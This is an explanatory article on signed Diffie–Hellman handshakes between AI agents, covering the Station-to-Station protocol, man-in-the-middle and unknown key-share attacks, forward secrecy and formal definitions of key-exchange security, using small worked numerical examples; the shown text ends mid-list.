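# Signed Diffie–Hellman handshakes between AI agents: authentication, key confirmation and the unknown key-share attack

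## Agents, principals and the cryptography behind a secure channel

In a signed Diffie–Hellman handshake, two computers exchange a few messages to agree on a secret key over a network that anyone may be reading, and use digital signatures to show each other who they are. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the key exchange in 1976. In 1992, Diffie, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener added signatures to it in the Station-to-Station protocol. Protocols derived from that design now protect internet traffic, and AI agents that need a private channel can use the same kind of handshake.

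Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent, A, and wants to buy parts through a supplier's sales agent, B. A and B have never been in contact. A has to send B an order with a prepayment, at a price the manufacturer would rather keep from its competitors. One of those competitors runs an agent, E, which has an account in good standing with B.

*SIGMA*, Krawczyk's paper on the design of signed Diffie–Hellman protocols, retells an example from the Station-to-Station paper in which customer A sends an electronic cheque to a bank, B, where the attacker, Eve, also has an account. If the bank attributes the cheque to Eve, she gets the money. The supplier's agent can make the same mistake and credit A's prepayment to Eve's account, even though Eve never learns the key. Cryptographers call this an unknown key-share attack.

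An agent here is a program, driven by an AI model, that sends messages and takes actions for someone. A principal is the person, organisation or separately named agent to which a key, message or action is attributed. The manufacturer is the principal behind A's order, so it owes the supplier money. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an agent has no legal personhood and gets its identity by delegation from a human or an organisation. They describe companies in finance, healthcare and IT whose agents already start sub-agents and act across organisational boundaries without continuous human supervision, over protocols such as A2A (Agent2Agent).

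Inside one company, an administrator can look up which program placed an order. The supplier cannot look this up in the manufacturer's systems, so B has to rely on what arrives over the network. B cannot recognise A by its manner of writing, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once, and the same weights can give different outputs on the same input. B can check a key instead. But by the figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identity principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software. If ten agents share one key, B cannot tell them apart.

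### The exchange in small numbers

Diffie–Hellman starts from two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. All arithmetic is modulo p, which means that after every multiplication one keeps only the remainder on division by p. Young, in *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, a university lecture, works through the case p = 23 and g = 5. With the manufacturer's and the supplier's agents in the two roles, it goes like this:

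1. A picks a secret number x = 6 and sends the key share g^x = 5^6 mod 23 = 8.
2. B picks a secret number y = 15 and sends the key share g^y = 5^15 mod 23 = 19.
3. A raises B's key share to its own secret: 19^6 mod 23 = 2.
4. B raises A's key share to its own secret: 8^15 mod 23 = 2.

Both now hold the number 2, which never crossed the network. It works because the order of the exponents makes no difference: each side has computed g^(xy), here 5^90. (To check this by hand, note that the powers of 5 modulo 23 repeat every 22 steps. Since 90 is four times 22 plus 2, the answer is the same as for 5^2 = 25, which leaves 2.)

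An eavesdropper sees p = 23, g = 5, g^x = 8 and g^y = 19. Multiplying the two key shares gives g^(x+y), which doesn't help to find the shared secret g^(xy). The obvious attack is to recover x from g^x, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. This is easy when p is as small as 23. The successive powers of 5 modulo 23 are 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, so x = 6.

Real groups are far larger because the honest parties' work grows slowly with the size of p, while the eavesdropper's grows very fast. Raising a number to a 2,048-bit power takes about two thousand squarings and at most as many further multiplications, which a computer does in a moment. Recovering the exponent is much harder, although the known methods are far faster than trying every possibility. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, computed a discrete logarithm modulo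 a 795-bit prime (240 decimal digits); the previous record, from 2016, was 768 bits. Young's lecture gives an estimate of more than the lifetime of the universe for a prime of around 300 digits, which seems to overstate the difficulty given that result. Common advice today is to use a prime of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

According to *Authentication Protocols and Key Establishment* (van Oorschot, 2021), a large group is safe only if p − 1 has at least one very large prime factor, and each side must also check the key share it receives. If an attacker replaces a key share with 0, the resulting key is 0. A key share of 1 gives the key 1, and a key share of p − 1 (22 in the small example) can only give 1 or p − 1. A program detects these values only if it is written to check for them.

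Many systems now use points on an elliptic curve instead of numbers modulo p, which allows much shorter keys. The notation g^x carries over, and Krawczyk uses it for any group that satisfies the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, nobody given g, g^x and g^y can feasibly tell g^(xy) from g^z, where z is a fresh random number. This is a stronger condition than an eavesdropper being unable to compute the key, because the key must also look to the eavesdropper like a random element of the group.

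### The attacker in the middle

None of this helps against an attacker who can change messages as well as read them. Nothing in the number 19 ties it to the supplier. If E controls the connection, it can hold back both key shares, send its own in their place, and so run one exchange with A and another with B. Say E picks the secret 13 for A's side and 9 for B's:

| | Exchange between A and E | Exchange between E and B |
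|---|---|---|
| Honest party's secret | x = 6 | y = 15 |
| Honest party's key share | 8 | 19 |
| E's secret | 13 | 9 |
| Key share E sends in place of the real one | 21 | 11 |
| Resulting key | 18 | 10 |

A computes 21^6 mod 23 = 18, and E gets the same number as 8^13 mod 23. B computes 11^15 mod 23 = 10, which E gets as 19^9 mod 23. E, the attacker, therefore knows both keys. When A encrypts its order under 18, E decrypts it, reads the price, changes the delivery address if that is useful, encrypts the result under 10 and sends it to B. Encryption and decryption work at both ends, so neither agent sees any sign of trouble. This is the man-in-the-middle attack, and it lets E read, change or forge any message in the conversation.

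A cannot detect E by asking its correspondent for a password, even one that the two companies agreed on by telephone. If A asks for it before sending the order, E puts the same question to B, gets the password, and passes it back to A. Van Oorschot, one of the designers of Station-to-Station, warns more generally that running a key exchange and an identity check as separate protocols and then trying to combine them "tends to end badly". One integrated protocol has to do both jobs, so that the party that proves its identity is also the party that holds the key.

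### Signatures, MACs, derived keys and certificates

The repairs all draw on the same few tools.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys, a private one that A keeps and a public one that A gives out. Only the holder of A's private key can make sig_A(m), A's signature on the message m, and anyone with the public key can verify it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the everyday example of a web browser, which relies on such a scheme to check that it has reached the authentic site. The usual security standard requires that even an attacker who has obtained A's signatures on messages of the attacker's choosing be unable to produce A's signature on a new one.

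A *message authentication code*, or MAC, does a similar job with a single secret key K. Only someone who holds K can compute or check the tag mac_K(m), a short string. If someone alters m in transit, the tag no longer matches. Every holder of K can compute the tag, so a correct MAC shows that one of them produced it, but not which one. The notation {m}_K means the encryption of m under K.

A *key derivation function* turns the raw Diffie–Hellman value g^(xy) into keys fit for use. One is the session key, K_s, which protects the conversation. A well-designed protocol also derives a separate key, K_m, for MACs inside the handshake. Krawczyk criticizes the original Station-to-Station design for using one key for both purposes, because the handshake messages then leak some information about the session key, which is supposed to look random after the handshake.

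To verify A's signature, B must know which public key is A's. A *certificate*, cert_A, is a statement that a public key belongs to the name A, signed by a trusted body called the *certification authority*. B needs the authority's own public key to verify the certificate, and has to get that key by some other route. Browser makers, for instance, build the authorities' keys into the browser. Two companies could also exchange public keys in person. Some authorities, but not all, require proof of possession before they sign, meaning that whoever registers a public key must show that they hold the matching private key.

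The natural way to repair the unsigned exchange is for each agent to sign the key shares. E can still send A the number 21, but it cannot produce the supplier's signature on it, so A ends the handshake. Signing stops the attack in the table, but does not by itself guarantee that A and B associate the resulting key with the same pair of names.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Whether a handshake is secure depends on what the attacker can do, and protocol designers assume a powerful attacker. In the model Krawczyk uses, the attacker controls the whole network. It can intercept, delay, delete, change or insert any message, and it decides when sessions start and how many run at once. Messages arrive only if the attacker lets them through, so merely forwarding one unchanged does not count as a successful attack, as van Oorschot notes. No handshake can stop such an attacker from blocking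 communication.

The attacker may also corrupt some parties by learning their long-term private keys. The model guarantees nothing about the sessions a corrupted party runs afterwards, since the attacker can impersonate that party at will. Session keys that the party had already used and erased must still stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. Other sessions must also remain secure if the attacker obtains the key or secret exponent of one session.

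E fits this model without having stolen anything. It is a legitimate customer with its own signing key and possibly its own certificate, but it does not follow the protocol. A supplier that opens accounts for any company that applies should expect some customers like that. So a handshake has to withstand attacks from parties B knows and does business with, as well as from strangers.

We assume the attacker cannot forge a signature or a MAC without the key, or tell g^(xy) from a random element. That assumption needs more care in December 2026 than it did a year ago. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, US security agencies had said that such discoveries affect some systems in use but pose no "immediate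 and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The US standards institute, NIST (2026), remains confident in its post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, and urges organisations to move to them faster. US and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as their goal for that move, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish theirs in the first half of 2027.

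Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had made it easier to forge signatures under 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used signature scheme. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. An agent whose certificate still relies on a 1,024-bit key is less secure than its handshake protocol would suggest.

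Krawczyk's analysis relies on the general properties of signatures and MACs rather than on particular algorithms, partly so that engineers can replace a weak algorithm and keep the protocol's design. Replacing an algorithm does not fix a flaw in the design, however. Suppose the handshake lets B believe it shares a key with E when it actually shares that key with A, and B therefore credits A's prepayment to E's account. E has not forged a signature or computed a discrete logarithm, so moving to post-quantum algorithms would not in itself prevent the error.

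## The Station-to-Station handshake, message by message

O'Higgins, Diffie and two colleagues presented the Station-to-Station protocol (STS) in 1987 as a way to secure calls over ISDN, a digital telephone network. Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener described it in full in 1992. Like the purchasing agent A and the sales agent B, two telephones had to agree on a key without earlier contact.

Wang (2004), in *Desired Features and Design Methodologies of Secure Authenticated Key Exchange Protocols*, lists the designers' goals. Only the two parties should be able to compute the key, and both should contribute to it, so that neither can choose it alone. Each should know who the other is. Someone who steals A's long-term key should not be able to read A's past conversations or pose as B to A. The protocol should not need timestamps, because it is hard to keep different computers' clocks synchronized.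 Neither party should have to sign something chosen entirely by the other, since anyone could then get its signature on a message of their choice.

### The three messages

Take the numbers from before: p = 23, g = 5, A's secret x = 6 and B's secret y = 15. The Diffie–Hellman key K is 2, and a run looks like this:

1. A → B: 8
2. B → A: 19, cert_B, {sig_B(19, 8)}_K
3. A → B: cert_A, {sig_A(8, 19)}_K

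Collins (1993), a mailing-list post titled *Re*, copies the protocol almost word for word from the 1992 paper. It gives the same three messages without the certificates. The paper's basic version assumes each party already knows the other's public key.

Message 1 is just a number, 8, and B rejects the unsafe values 0, 1 and 22. Wang describes a more thorough check, which requires a g whose powers form a group of prime size q. B then raises the key share to the power q and accepts it only if the result is 1. (The base 5 doesn't meet this requirement because its powers include all 22 numbers from 1 to 22, and 22 is not prime. The base 2 does, because it has 11 different powers modulo 23.) If the share passes, B picks y = 15 and computes its own share, 19, and the key, 2. B doesn't yet know who sent the 8, which could be A, the competitor's agent E, or anyone else who can reach B's address.

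B now signs the two key shares, its own first, and encrypts the signature under K. When message 2 arrives, A checks B's key share, 19, in the same way and computes K from it. A then verifies the authority's signature on cert_B, takes B's public key from the certificate, decrypts B's signature and verifies it on the pair (19, 8). If any of these checks fails, A ends the run.

*STS Protocol*, a short analysis of the handshake, sets out what A can conclude from this. Only B can have made the signature. B made it during this run, because it covers the 8 that A just picked. The encryption is meant to show that B also holds the key K. A signature alone could not show this, because both key shares cross the network in the clear and anyone with a signing key can sign them (van Oorschot, *Computer Security and the Internet*, 2021). A therefore has to reason that the party who holds K also signed.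 Van Oorschot calls this reasoning informal, and no proof of the protocol's security existed when Krawczyk wrote about it in 2003.

In message 3, A sends its certificate and its signature on (8, 19), again encrypted under K. B makes the corresponding checks and draws the corresponding conclusions. B cannot look up the manufacturer's account or take an order until this point, because it has only now learned that its caller presents A's certificate. A finishes once it sends the message and cannot tell whether the message arrives.

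The two signatures cover the same numbers in a different order, and they have to. Wang describes what happens if both parties sign the pair (19, 8). E lets messages 1 and 2 through, holds back A's message 3, and instead returns B's own certificate and encrypted signature to B. Everything verifies, and B concludes that it shares the key with another instance of itself. Wang is not sure that E could gain anything from this. A person would notice something odd, but a sales agent that runs in a hundred copies might have less reason to. With the order as STS has it, B expects a signature on (8, 19) and rejects its own. (Krawczyk writes the other party's share first in both signatures, which works just as well.)

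Van Oorschot's version also encrypts the certificates, so an eavesdropper cannot use them to identify the two companies. Anyone can still learn B's identity by sending their own message 1, because B replies with its certificate before authenticating the sender.

### Why each agent signs both key shares

Suppose first that the agents signed a message unrelated to the key shares. E could then run the man-in-the-middle attack from the previous section, in which it shares the key 18 with A and the key 10 with B. E would receive B's signature encrypted under 10, decrypt it, encrypt it again under 18 and pass it to A. It would do the same with A's signature, with the keys swapped. In Wang's step-by-step account of this attack, both agents accept and E reads everything.

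If each agent signs its own key share, this attack fails. So why sign the other party's share as well?

A signature on 8 alone never goes out of date. Krawczyk shows what an attacker could do with one if a single secret exponent leaked. Say that A signs only its own share, and that E has recorded the run above and later learns x = 6:

1. E computes the old key, 19^6 mod 23 = 2, and uses it to decrypt the recorded message 3. It now has sig_A(8).
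2. Months later E contacts B and sends the key share 8.
3. B picks a fresh secret, say 7, and answers with the key share 17.
4. E computes the new key, 17^6 mod 23 = 12, encrypts the old sig_A(8) under it, and sends the result with A's certificate.

Every check succeeds, so B accepts E as A. E can place orders in the manufacturer's name, with this supplier or any other, for as long as A's certificate is valid, without learning A's signing key. A leaked exponent should expose only the conversation it belongs to.

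Such a leak can happen without anyone breaking into a running handshake. Krawczyk (2018), in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Key Exchange Protocols*, gives the example of a file of precomputed exponents and key shares. If E steals the file and later sees A sign one of those shares, E has both the exponent and the signature needed for the attack.

In STS, the old signature covers the pair (8, 19). B has just sent 17, so it expects a signature on (8, 17), which E cannot make. The other party's key share thus serves as a random challenge. Krawczyk notes that signing an actual random challenge, a fresh number chosen and sent by the other party, would work equally well. A protocol needs one if it lets parties reuse a key share across sessions.

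The 1992 paper makes a weaker case for this part of the design. According to Wang, its three authors knew of an attack only in a special case. E sends the key share g^0 = 1, which makes the key 1 whatever B picks. An RSA signature on a number m is m^d modulo n, where d is the private exponent and n is part of the public key. If the signer does not hash the number first, everyone's signature on 1 is 1, so E can produce A's without any key. Hashing before signing prevents this, as does rejecting a key share of 1. Wang adds that the encryption already protects against replay, since an old message 3 is encrypted under an old key. That is true only while the exponents stay secret, and Krawczyk's attack starts from a leaked exponent.

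An agent that signed only the other party's share, and not its own, would sign any number it received, which the designers wanted to avoid. They could not suggest a general attack on this version, however, and twelve years later Wang left open whether one exists.

### Encrypting the signature or adding a MAC

Unencrypted signatures would keep out the man in the middle. Diffie and his colleagues encrypted them because they had discovered the unknown key-share attack. In that attack E does not know the key, so they required each party to show that it knows the key.

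They described two ways of showing it. The version above, with the signature encrypted under K, now goes by the name STS-ENC. In the other, STS-MAC, the signature travels in the clear with a MAC of it alongside. Message 1 stays the same, and the other two become:

- Message 2, B → A: 19, cert_B, sig_B(19, 8), mac_K(sig_B(19, 8))
- Message 3, A → B: cert_A, sig_A(8, 19), mac_K(sig_A(8, 19))

Wang credits STS-MAC to *Unknown Key-Share Attacks on the Station-to-Station (STS) Protocol* (Blake-Wilson and Menezes, 1999). That seems to be a mistake, since Krawczyk and *Method for preventing key share attacks* (2001), a US patent application on repairs to STS, both trace it to the 1992 paper. Krawczyk adds that the 1992 paper offered STS-MAC for situations where strong encryption was unavailable, for example because of export controls, and did not present it as more secure.

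The MAC is nevertheless a better choice than encryption. The patent application calls the use of encryption here "suspect", because encryption is designed to keep a message confidential, not to prove that the sender holds a key. Krawczyk illustrates the same objection with XOR ciphers, which use the key to generate a long string of random-looking bits, called a pad. The cipher flips each message bit where the pad has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The receiver decrypts the message by applying the same pad again.

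Suppose A encrypts its name along with its signature, which ought to be safer than encrypting the signature alone. In ASCII, the letter A is 01000001 and the letter E is 01000101, so they differ in one bit.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| The letter A | 01000001 |
| Pad, known only to A and B | 01101100 |
| What A sends | 00101101 |
| What E passes on, with one bit flipped | 00101001 |
| What B gets after applying the pad | 01000101, the letter E |

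E has turned a valid encryption of "A" into a valid encryption of "E" without knowing the key or any of the pad. It only had to know what the message said and where the name appeared. With this kind of cipher, B therefore can't conclude that whoever sent a ciphertext that decrypts sensibly holds the key. To complete the deception, E also needs A's signature to verify under E's name, which it can arrange if a certification authority lets it register A's public key as its own. Krawczyk names counter mode and stream ciphers among the schemes with this weakness. He also points out that CBC, a common encryption mode that works differently, doesn't guarantee proof of key possession either.

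With a MAC, E would need K to compute the right tag for a changed message. But in STS-MAC, the MAC covers only the signature. Neither agent uses K to protect the accompanying certificate, from which B reads the name. The MAC version is also less private, because an eavesdropper who has A's public key can verify the signature and learn that A took part.

### Forward secrecy

In the late 1970s, the code clerk Christopher Boyce copied American keys that should already have been destroyed and sold them to the Soviet Union. Jerry Whitworth later did much the same with US Navy keys. A buyer who had recorded the encrypted traffic could use the old keys to read it. STS was designed partly to make used keys worthless to spies. C. G. Günther coined the term "perfect forward secrecy" in 1990, according to the encyclopedia article *Forward secrecy*, and the 1992 paper adopted it.

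In a simpler scheme, A makes up a session key and sends it to B encrypted under B's long-term public key. Anyone who records that message and steals B's private key years later can recover the session key and use it to decrypt the conversation. The same theft exposes every other session key that B received this way.

STS uses the long-term keys only for signing. Suppose E records A's handshake and order, and a year later steals both companies' signing keys. E can then impersonate either company from that point on. But the recording contains only the public values 8 and 19 and material encrypted under K, and the signing keys don't help E compute the shared secret 2 from 8 and 19.

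For this to work, according to Van Oorschot, both agents must pick new secrets x and y for every run and delete them beyond recovery afterwards. They must also delete the session key once the conversation is over. Krawczyk adds that it must be impossible to work out old exponents from anything else on the machine. For example, if a program gets its exponents from a pseudorandom generator, a thief who copies the generator's current state must not be able to run it backwards.

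Secrets are hard to delete because a system can copy them without anyone intending it. Van Oorschot describes how a system crash can write the contents of memory to disk, and a routine backup can then copy the keys to a cloud server. An operator who saves snapshots of a running agent in order to restart it later could also keep x unintentionally.

Some systems use one exponent for many sessions to save computation. Krawczyk's design allows this, but forward secrecy then begins only when the last of those sessions has ended and the exponent has been erased. The session keys must also depend on a number that never repeats. Wang notes that if both agents kept their exponents permanently, they would have the same Diffie–Hellman key in every session, and an attacker who learned either exponent could read everything they had sent each other.

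Even when all the conditions hold, forward secrecy protects recorded traffic against later theft of long-term keys, but little else. If B keeps A's order in a log, anyone who steals the log can read the price. Anyone who finds a way to compute discrete logarithms in the group that A and B used can decrypt the recorded traffic using the key shares in it. Forward secrecy also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen key to impersonate its owner. *Split keys for station-to-station (STS) protocols* considers a different precaution, splitting a party's key between two machines, such as two computers in a data centre, to make the device harder to clone.

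### A separate key for the handshake

STS as published in 1992 uses K both inside the handshake and as the session key. According to the patent application, this lets an eavesdropper who is given a number test whether it is A and B's session key or a random value. In STS-MAC, the eavesdropper has B's signature and the MAC of that signature, and can recompute the MAC with the number as the key. If the result matches, the number is almost certainly the session key. In STS-ENC, the eavesdropper can decrypt message 2 with the number and check whether the result is a valid signature.

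With p = 23, the eavesdropper could try all 22 possibilities. In a group of realistic size there are too many to try, so the test does not let it find the key. But the key no longer looks random to an outsider, and security proofs for the later encryption generally assume that it does.

Another problem arises if K serves as both a MAC key in the handshake and an encryption key for the order. Each algorithm may be secure on its own, but its designers did not consider what an attacker might learn from a different algorithm's use of the same key. The usual rule, called key separation, is that a key should have only one purpose.

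Deriving separate keys K_m and K_s fixes both problems. The patent application suggests hashing g^(xy) and cutting the result in two, or applying two independent hash functions. The eavesdropper can still test guesses at K_m against the recorded MACs, but learns nothing about K_s from K_m. The same goes for STS-ENC, with an encryption key in place of K_m.

The two keys have to be independent, and Krawczyk shows how a reasonable-looking design can fail here. In one later variant of STS, the agents drop the encryption and the MAC, and include a hash of g^(xy) in what they sign. Some signature schemes allow anyone to recover the signed data, so an eavesdropper may learn this hash. Nobody can compute g^(xy) from the hash, but the hash can be enough to compute K_s. Suppose the hash function is SHA-1, and the program derives K_s with HMAC, a standard MAC built from the same hash function, using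 g^(xy) as the key. HMAC first hashes any key longer than 512 bits, so it replaces a 2,048-bit g^(xy) with its SHA-1 hash. The eavesdropper already has that hash, so it can compute K_s as easily as A and B can.

With separate keys, a correct MAC proves that the other agent has computed g^(xy) and so can compute K_s, but not that it has computed K_s. The patent application suggests that this difference may not matter in practice, since an agent could prove it held K_s and delete it a moment later.

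## What mutual authentication and key confirmation guarantee

At the end of an STS run, A and B both hold the key 2, and each has checked the other's identity by verifying its signature. This is mutual authentication. People often call the resulting key "authenticated", but that word can refer to several guarantees, and a handshake may provide only some of them. Consistency is the guarantee that keeps A's prepayment out of E's account.

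| Guarantee | What it means when A finishes a run with B |
|---|---|
| Implicit key authentication | Nobody other than B could have learned A's key |
| Key confirmation | The other party has computed the key, or is able to |
| Explicit key authentication | Nobody other than B could have learned the key, and B has computed it or is able to |
| Secrecy | No third party can tell the key from a random one |
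| Consistency | If B has accepted the same key, B believes it shares that key with A |
| Aliveness | B took part while the run was going on |
| Peer awareness | B took part, and started a matching session with A in particular |

The first three definitions follow *Authenticated Diffie–Hellman Key Agreement Protocols* (Blake-Wilson and Menezes, 1999), and the other four follow Krawczyk. "Honest" here means only that a party follows the protocol.

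### One guarantee without another

Suppose A picks a key at random and sends it to B encrypted under B's RSA public key. Only B can decrypt it, so A has implicit key authentication. But as van Oorschot points out, A doesn't know whether B received the key. B may even have been switched off, so A has neither key confirmation nor aliveness. B can't tell who sent the key, because anyone can encrypt one under B's public key.

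In the unsigned exchange, A can have key confirmation without authentication. E shares the key 18 with A, computes a MAC on some agreed text under that key, and sends it to A. The MAC is correct, so A knows that the other party holds the key, but not that the other party is E. Blake-Wilson and Menezes conclude that key confirmation is not useful by itself.

A protocol can guarantee aliveness without secrecy. If B signs a fresh random number from A separately from the key exchange, E can relay the number and the signature. A then correctly concludes that B is online, but E still knows both keys.

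Secrecy in Krawczyk's sense is stricter than implicit key authentication. Only A and B can compute the STS key, and van Oorschot concludes that the protocol gives both parties explicit key authentication. But an eavesdropper can test whether a given number is the session key in the 1992 version, so that version fails Krawczyk's secrecy requirement.

Two agents can also agree on who they are talking to and on the session key without the key being secret. Suppose they both sign both names and both key shares, but a bug derives the session key from the public values 8 and 19 instead of from the shared secret 2. A and B each identify the other correctly, but anyone who was listening can compute their key.

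### Consistency

The requirement concerns two honest parties, A and B:

*If A accepts key K with peer B, and B accepts key K with peer P, then P = A.*

In the supplier's case, A accepts the key 2 with peer B, while B accepts it with peer E. P is E, so consistency fails. Secrecy holds because E doesn't know the key, and A is right about its peer. The only error is the peer name B stored with the key.

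The condition has two "accepts" in it. If B never accepts the key, consistency holds whatever A believes.

Krawczyk calls authentication and secrecy "very natural and broadly accepted", but consistency "much trickier and many times overlooked". His evidence is that the misbinding attack, his name for the unknown key-share attack, works against many protocols that look sound. He thinks simple intuition is a poor guide here, and challenges the reader to pick out the secure protocols from four signed exchanges that differ only in which names and tags they include.

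Designers probably also miss consistency because it is a relation between two parties' records, and neither party sees the other's. Each party can still ask who its peer is and who else could know the key. A test with two honest agents and no attacker won't reveal a problem, because their records agree. After an attack, A's log lists a normal session with B, and B's log lists a normal session with E.

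Some definitions also leave this case out. Blake-Wilson and Menezes describe an attack by Kaliski on a key agreement protocol called MQV, in which B believes it shares a key with E but actually shares it with A. They stress that the attack doesn't contradict mutual implicit key authentication, because that guarantee is defined only for runs in which B's peer is honest, and E isn't. So a protocol can meet its stated goal even when B is wrong about who will be sending it orders.

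### Matching conversations

*Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) gave the first definitions precise enough to prove such protocols secure. The parties in its model share a long-term secret key instead of using signatures, but later work extended the approach to public keys.

Mutual authentication is hard to define when the attacker is assumed to carry every message, because A then never talks to B directly. But an attacker who forwards every message unchanged does no harm, since a wire would do the same. A protocol is secure if this is the only way the attacker can get a party to accept.

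To make this precise, they treat each run at each party as a separate session, labelled with its owner, its intended peer and a number. Sessions never communicate directly. The attacker hands a message to a session, gets the reply, and decides what to do with it. A session's *conversation* is the list of messages it received and sent, with the times. For an undisturbed STS run, assuming for now that B knows from the start whom it is dealing with, the two conversations are:

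| Time | Session | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, with peer B | signal to start | 8 |
| 1 | B, with peer A | 8 | message 2 |
| 2 | A, with peer B | message 2 | message 3 |
| 3 | B, with peer A | message 3 | nothing |

B's conversation matches A's if each message A sent, except possibly the last, later reached B, and B's reply was the next message A received. A's conversation matches B's only if that last message also arrived.

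A secure mutual authentication protocol must ensure that both parties accept if their conversations match, and that the probability of any party accepting without a matching conversation at its intended peer is negligible. Negligible means that as the security parameter k, which sets the key length, grows, the probability eventually falls below 1/kⁿ for every positive integer n.

This definition covers consistency because of the labels. When A accepts with peer B, the matching conversation must be in a session that both belongs to B and has A as its intended peer. In the supplier's case, B's session has E as its peer, so A has accepted without a match and the protocol fails to meet the definition, even if E forwarded most of the messages unchanged.

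Bellare and Rogaway's own protocol, MAP1, includes the parties' names in its tags. A sends a random number R_A. B replies with its own random number R_B and a tag, computed under the shared key, on the list (B, A, R_A, R_B). A answers with a tag on (A, R_B). The random numbers must be unpredictable, so a counter would not work. MAP1 gives full mutual authentication but no session key. Van Oorschot warns that across a network, an attacker may be able to take over a session after such a check has finished.

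Matching conversations may be too strict a requirement. Bellare and Rogaway concede that some parts of a message might be irrelevant to authentication, a point they credit to the 1992 STS paper. For example, a signature in ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, is a pair of numbers (r, s), and anyone can turn it into a second valid signature on the same message, (r, −s). If E does this in transit, the conversations no longer match, even though neither party has a false belief.

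The 1993 attacker is also an outsider with no long-term key, unlike E, a customer in good standing. Blake-Wilson, Johnson and Menezes (1997), in *Key Agreement Protocols and their Security Analysis*, moved the model to public keys and let the attacker corrupt parties. An attacker who corrupts a party learns the party's private key and can replace the party's key pair with another valid pair. Since the pair has to be valid, this attacker can't register A's public key as its own without knowing A's private key. A proof in this model therefore doesn't cover a certification authority that skips proof of possession. Blake-Wilson and Menezes's 1999 survey explicitly assumes the authority has checked that each registrant holds its private key.

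### Treating a wrong name as a leaked key

In *Analysis of Key-Exchange Protocols and Their Use for Building Secure Channels* (2001), Canetti and Krawczyk match sessions by their labels instead of comparing conversations. A's session matches B's if A's lists B as the peer, B's lists A, and both have the same session identifier.

Their attacker has the powers described earlier. Besides controlling the network, it can read the secrets of an unfinished session, ask for the key of a finished one, or corrupt a party. At some point it picks a finished session as its target and receives either the real session key or a random one, depending on a coin toss. It has to guess which. It may not use its powers on the target session or on the matching one, since either would simply give it the answer. (It may corrupt a party once that party has erased the session key, which is how the definition includes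 forward secrecy.)

A protocol is "SK-secure" if it meets two conditions:

1. When two uncorrupted parties complete matching sessions, they get the same key.
2. The attacker guesses the coin toss with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

Neither condition says anything about B being right about its peer. Yet a protocol that lets E mislead B fails the second one:

1. A finishes its session with peer B, and B finishes with peer E. Both hold K.
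2. The attacker chooses A's session as its target and receives a number.
3. It asks for the key of B's session. The rules allow this, because B's session names E and so doesn't match A's.
4. It compares the two numbers. If they are equal, it has almost certainly received the real key.

E never learns the key in the actual attack on the supplier. The handshake still fails the definition, because the definition allows an adversary to expose a session key at any session except the two that ought to have it.

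Canetti and Krawczyk's definition of SK-security doesn't require aliveness, peer awareness, or that a run ever finishes. They note that a protocol in which every session hangs forever satisfies it. They wanted to require only what a key exchange must provide for its main use, and they prove that an SK-secure protocol, properly combined with a secure MAC and secure encryption, gives two parties a secure channel. They say the 1993 definition of key exchange isn't enough for that. One important change is that their attacker can keep attacking after receiving the real or random key.

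### When a party learns the name only during the run

In both models, each session starts with its peer's name, but B learns A's name only from message 3. A may also start without B's name if several servers share the supplier's address.

In *Security Analysis of IKE's Signature-based Key-Exchange Protocol*, Canetti and Krawczyk adapted their model to this situation, which they call the post-specified peer setting. A session now starts with the party's own name, a session identifier and a destination address, and the peer's name is part of the output.

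This makes it harder to say which session matches A's. Suppose A has finished with peer B. Under the new rule, B's session with the same identifier is the match if either

- it hasn't finished yet, or
- it has finished and its output names A as the peer.

Both parts of the rule are necessary. If B's session counted as the match whatever name it ended up with, the attacker could never ask for B's key, and the four-step argument above would no longer work. Canetti and Krawczyk give an example of a protocol that is vulnerable to the unknown key-share attack but would count as secure under such a rule. If only a finished session counted, the attacker could read the shared secret out of B's unfinished session and use it to recognise A's key. This would rule out many reasonable protocols, including the signature-based one in the internet standard IKE.

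A secure protocol in this setting guarantees that the name each party learns is authentic, but not that it belongs to the peer the party wanted to reach. If A calls an address it found in a directory and completes a run with E, under E's own name, the handshake has worked as it should. A therefore has to check that the name is the supplier's before it sends the order. Canetti and Krawczyk leave it to separate policy software to decide whether to deal with the named peer.

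### Implicit and explicit key confirmation

Blake-Wilson and Menezes call key confirmation explicit if A is assured that B has computed the key, and implicit if A is assured only that B can compute it. A MAC under the session key K_s gives explicit confirmation, while a MAC under a separate key K_m gives only implicit confirmation. They prefer using K_m because it doesn't help an eavesdropper recognise K_s.

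According to the survey, A gives up almost no assurance by accepting implicit key confirmation, since B may lose K_s before using it even after proving that it computed the key. The survey therefore stops distinguishing implicit from explicit key confirmation.

Blake-Wilson and colleagues argued in 1997 that the main benefit of adding key confirmation to implicit key authentication is the assurance that A is really communicating with B at that moment. This is close to what Bellare and Rogaway call entity authentication.

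The application can supply key confirmation if the handshake doesn't, for example by starting its encrypted traffic with data that both sides know. If B's first encrypted reply is a sensible answer to A's order, that also shows that B has the key, but A gets this confirmation only after sending the order.

### Why the last sender is left in doubt

When A finishes its STS run by sending message 3, it can't know whether B will accept. When B receives the message, it knows that A has finished. Bellare and Rogaway describe this asymmetry between the sender and receiver of the last message as inherent in any authentication protocol with a fixed number of messages.

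Fischlin, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Key Confirmation in Key Exchange*, built the asymmetry into the first rigorous definition of key confirmation. They define two versions:

- *Full key confirmation*: when a party accepts, some other session has already accepted the same key.
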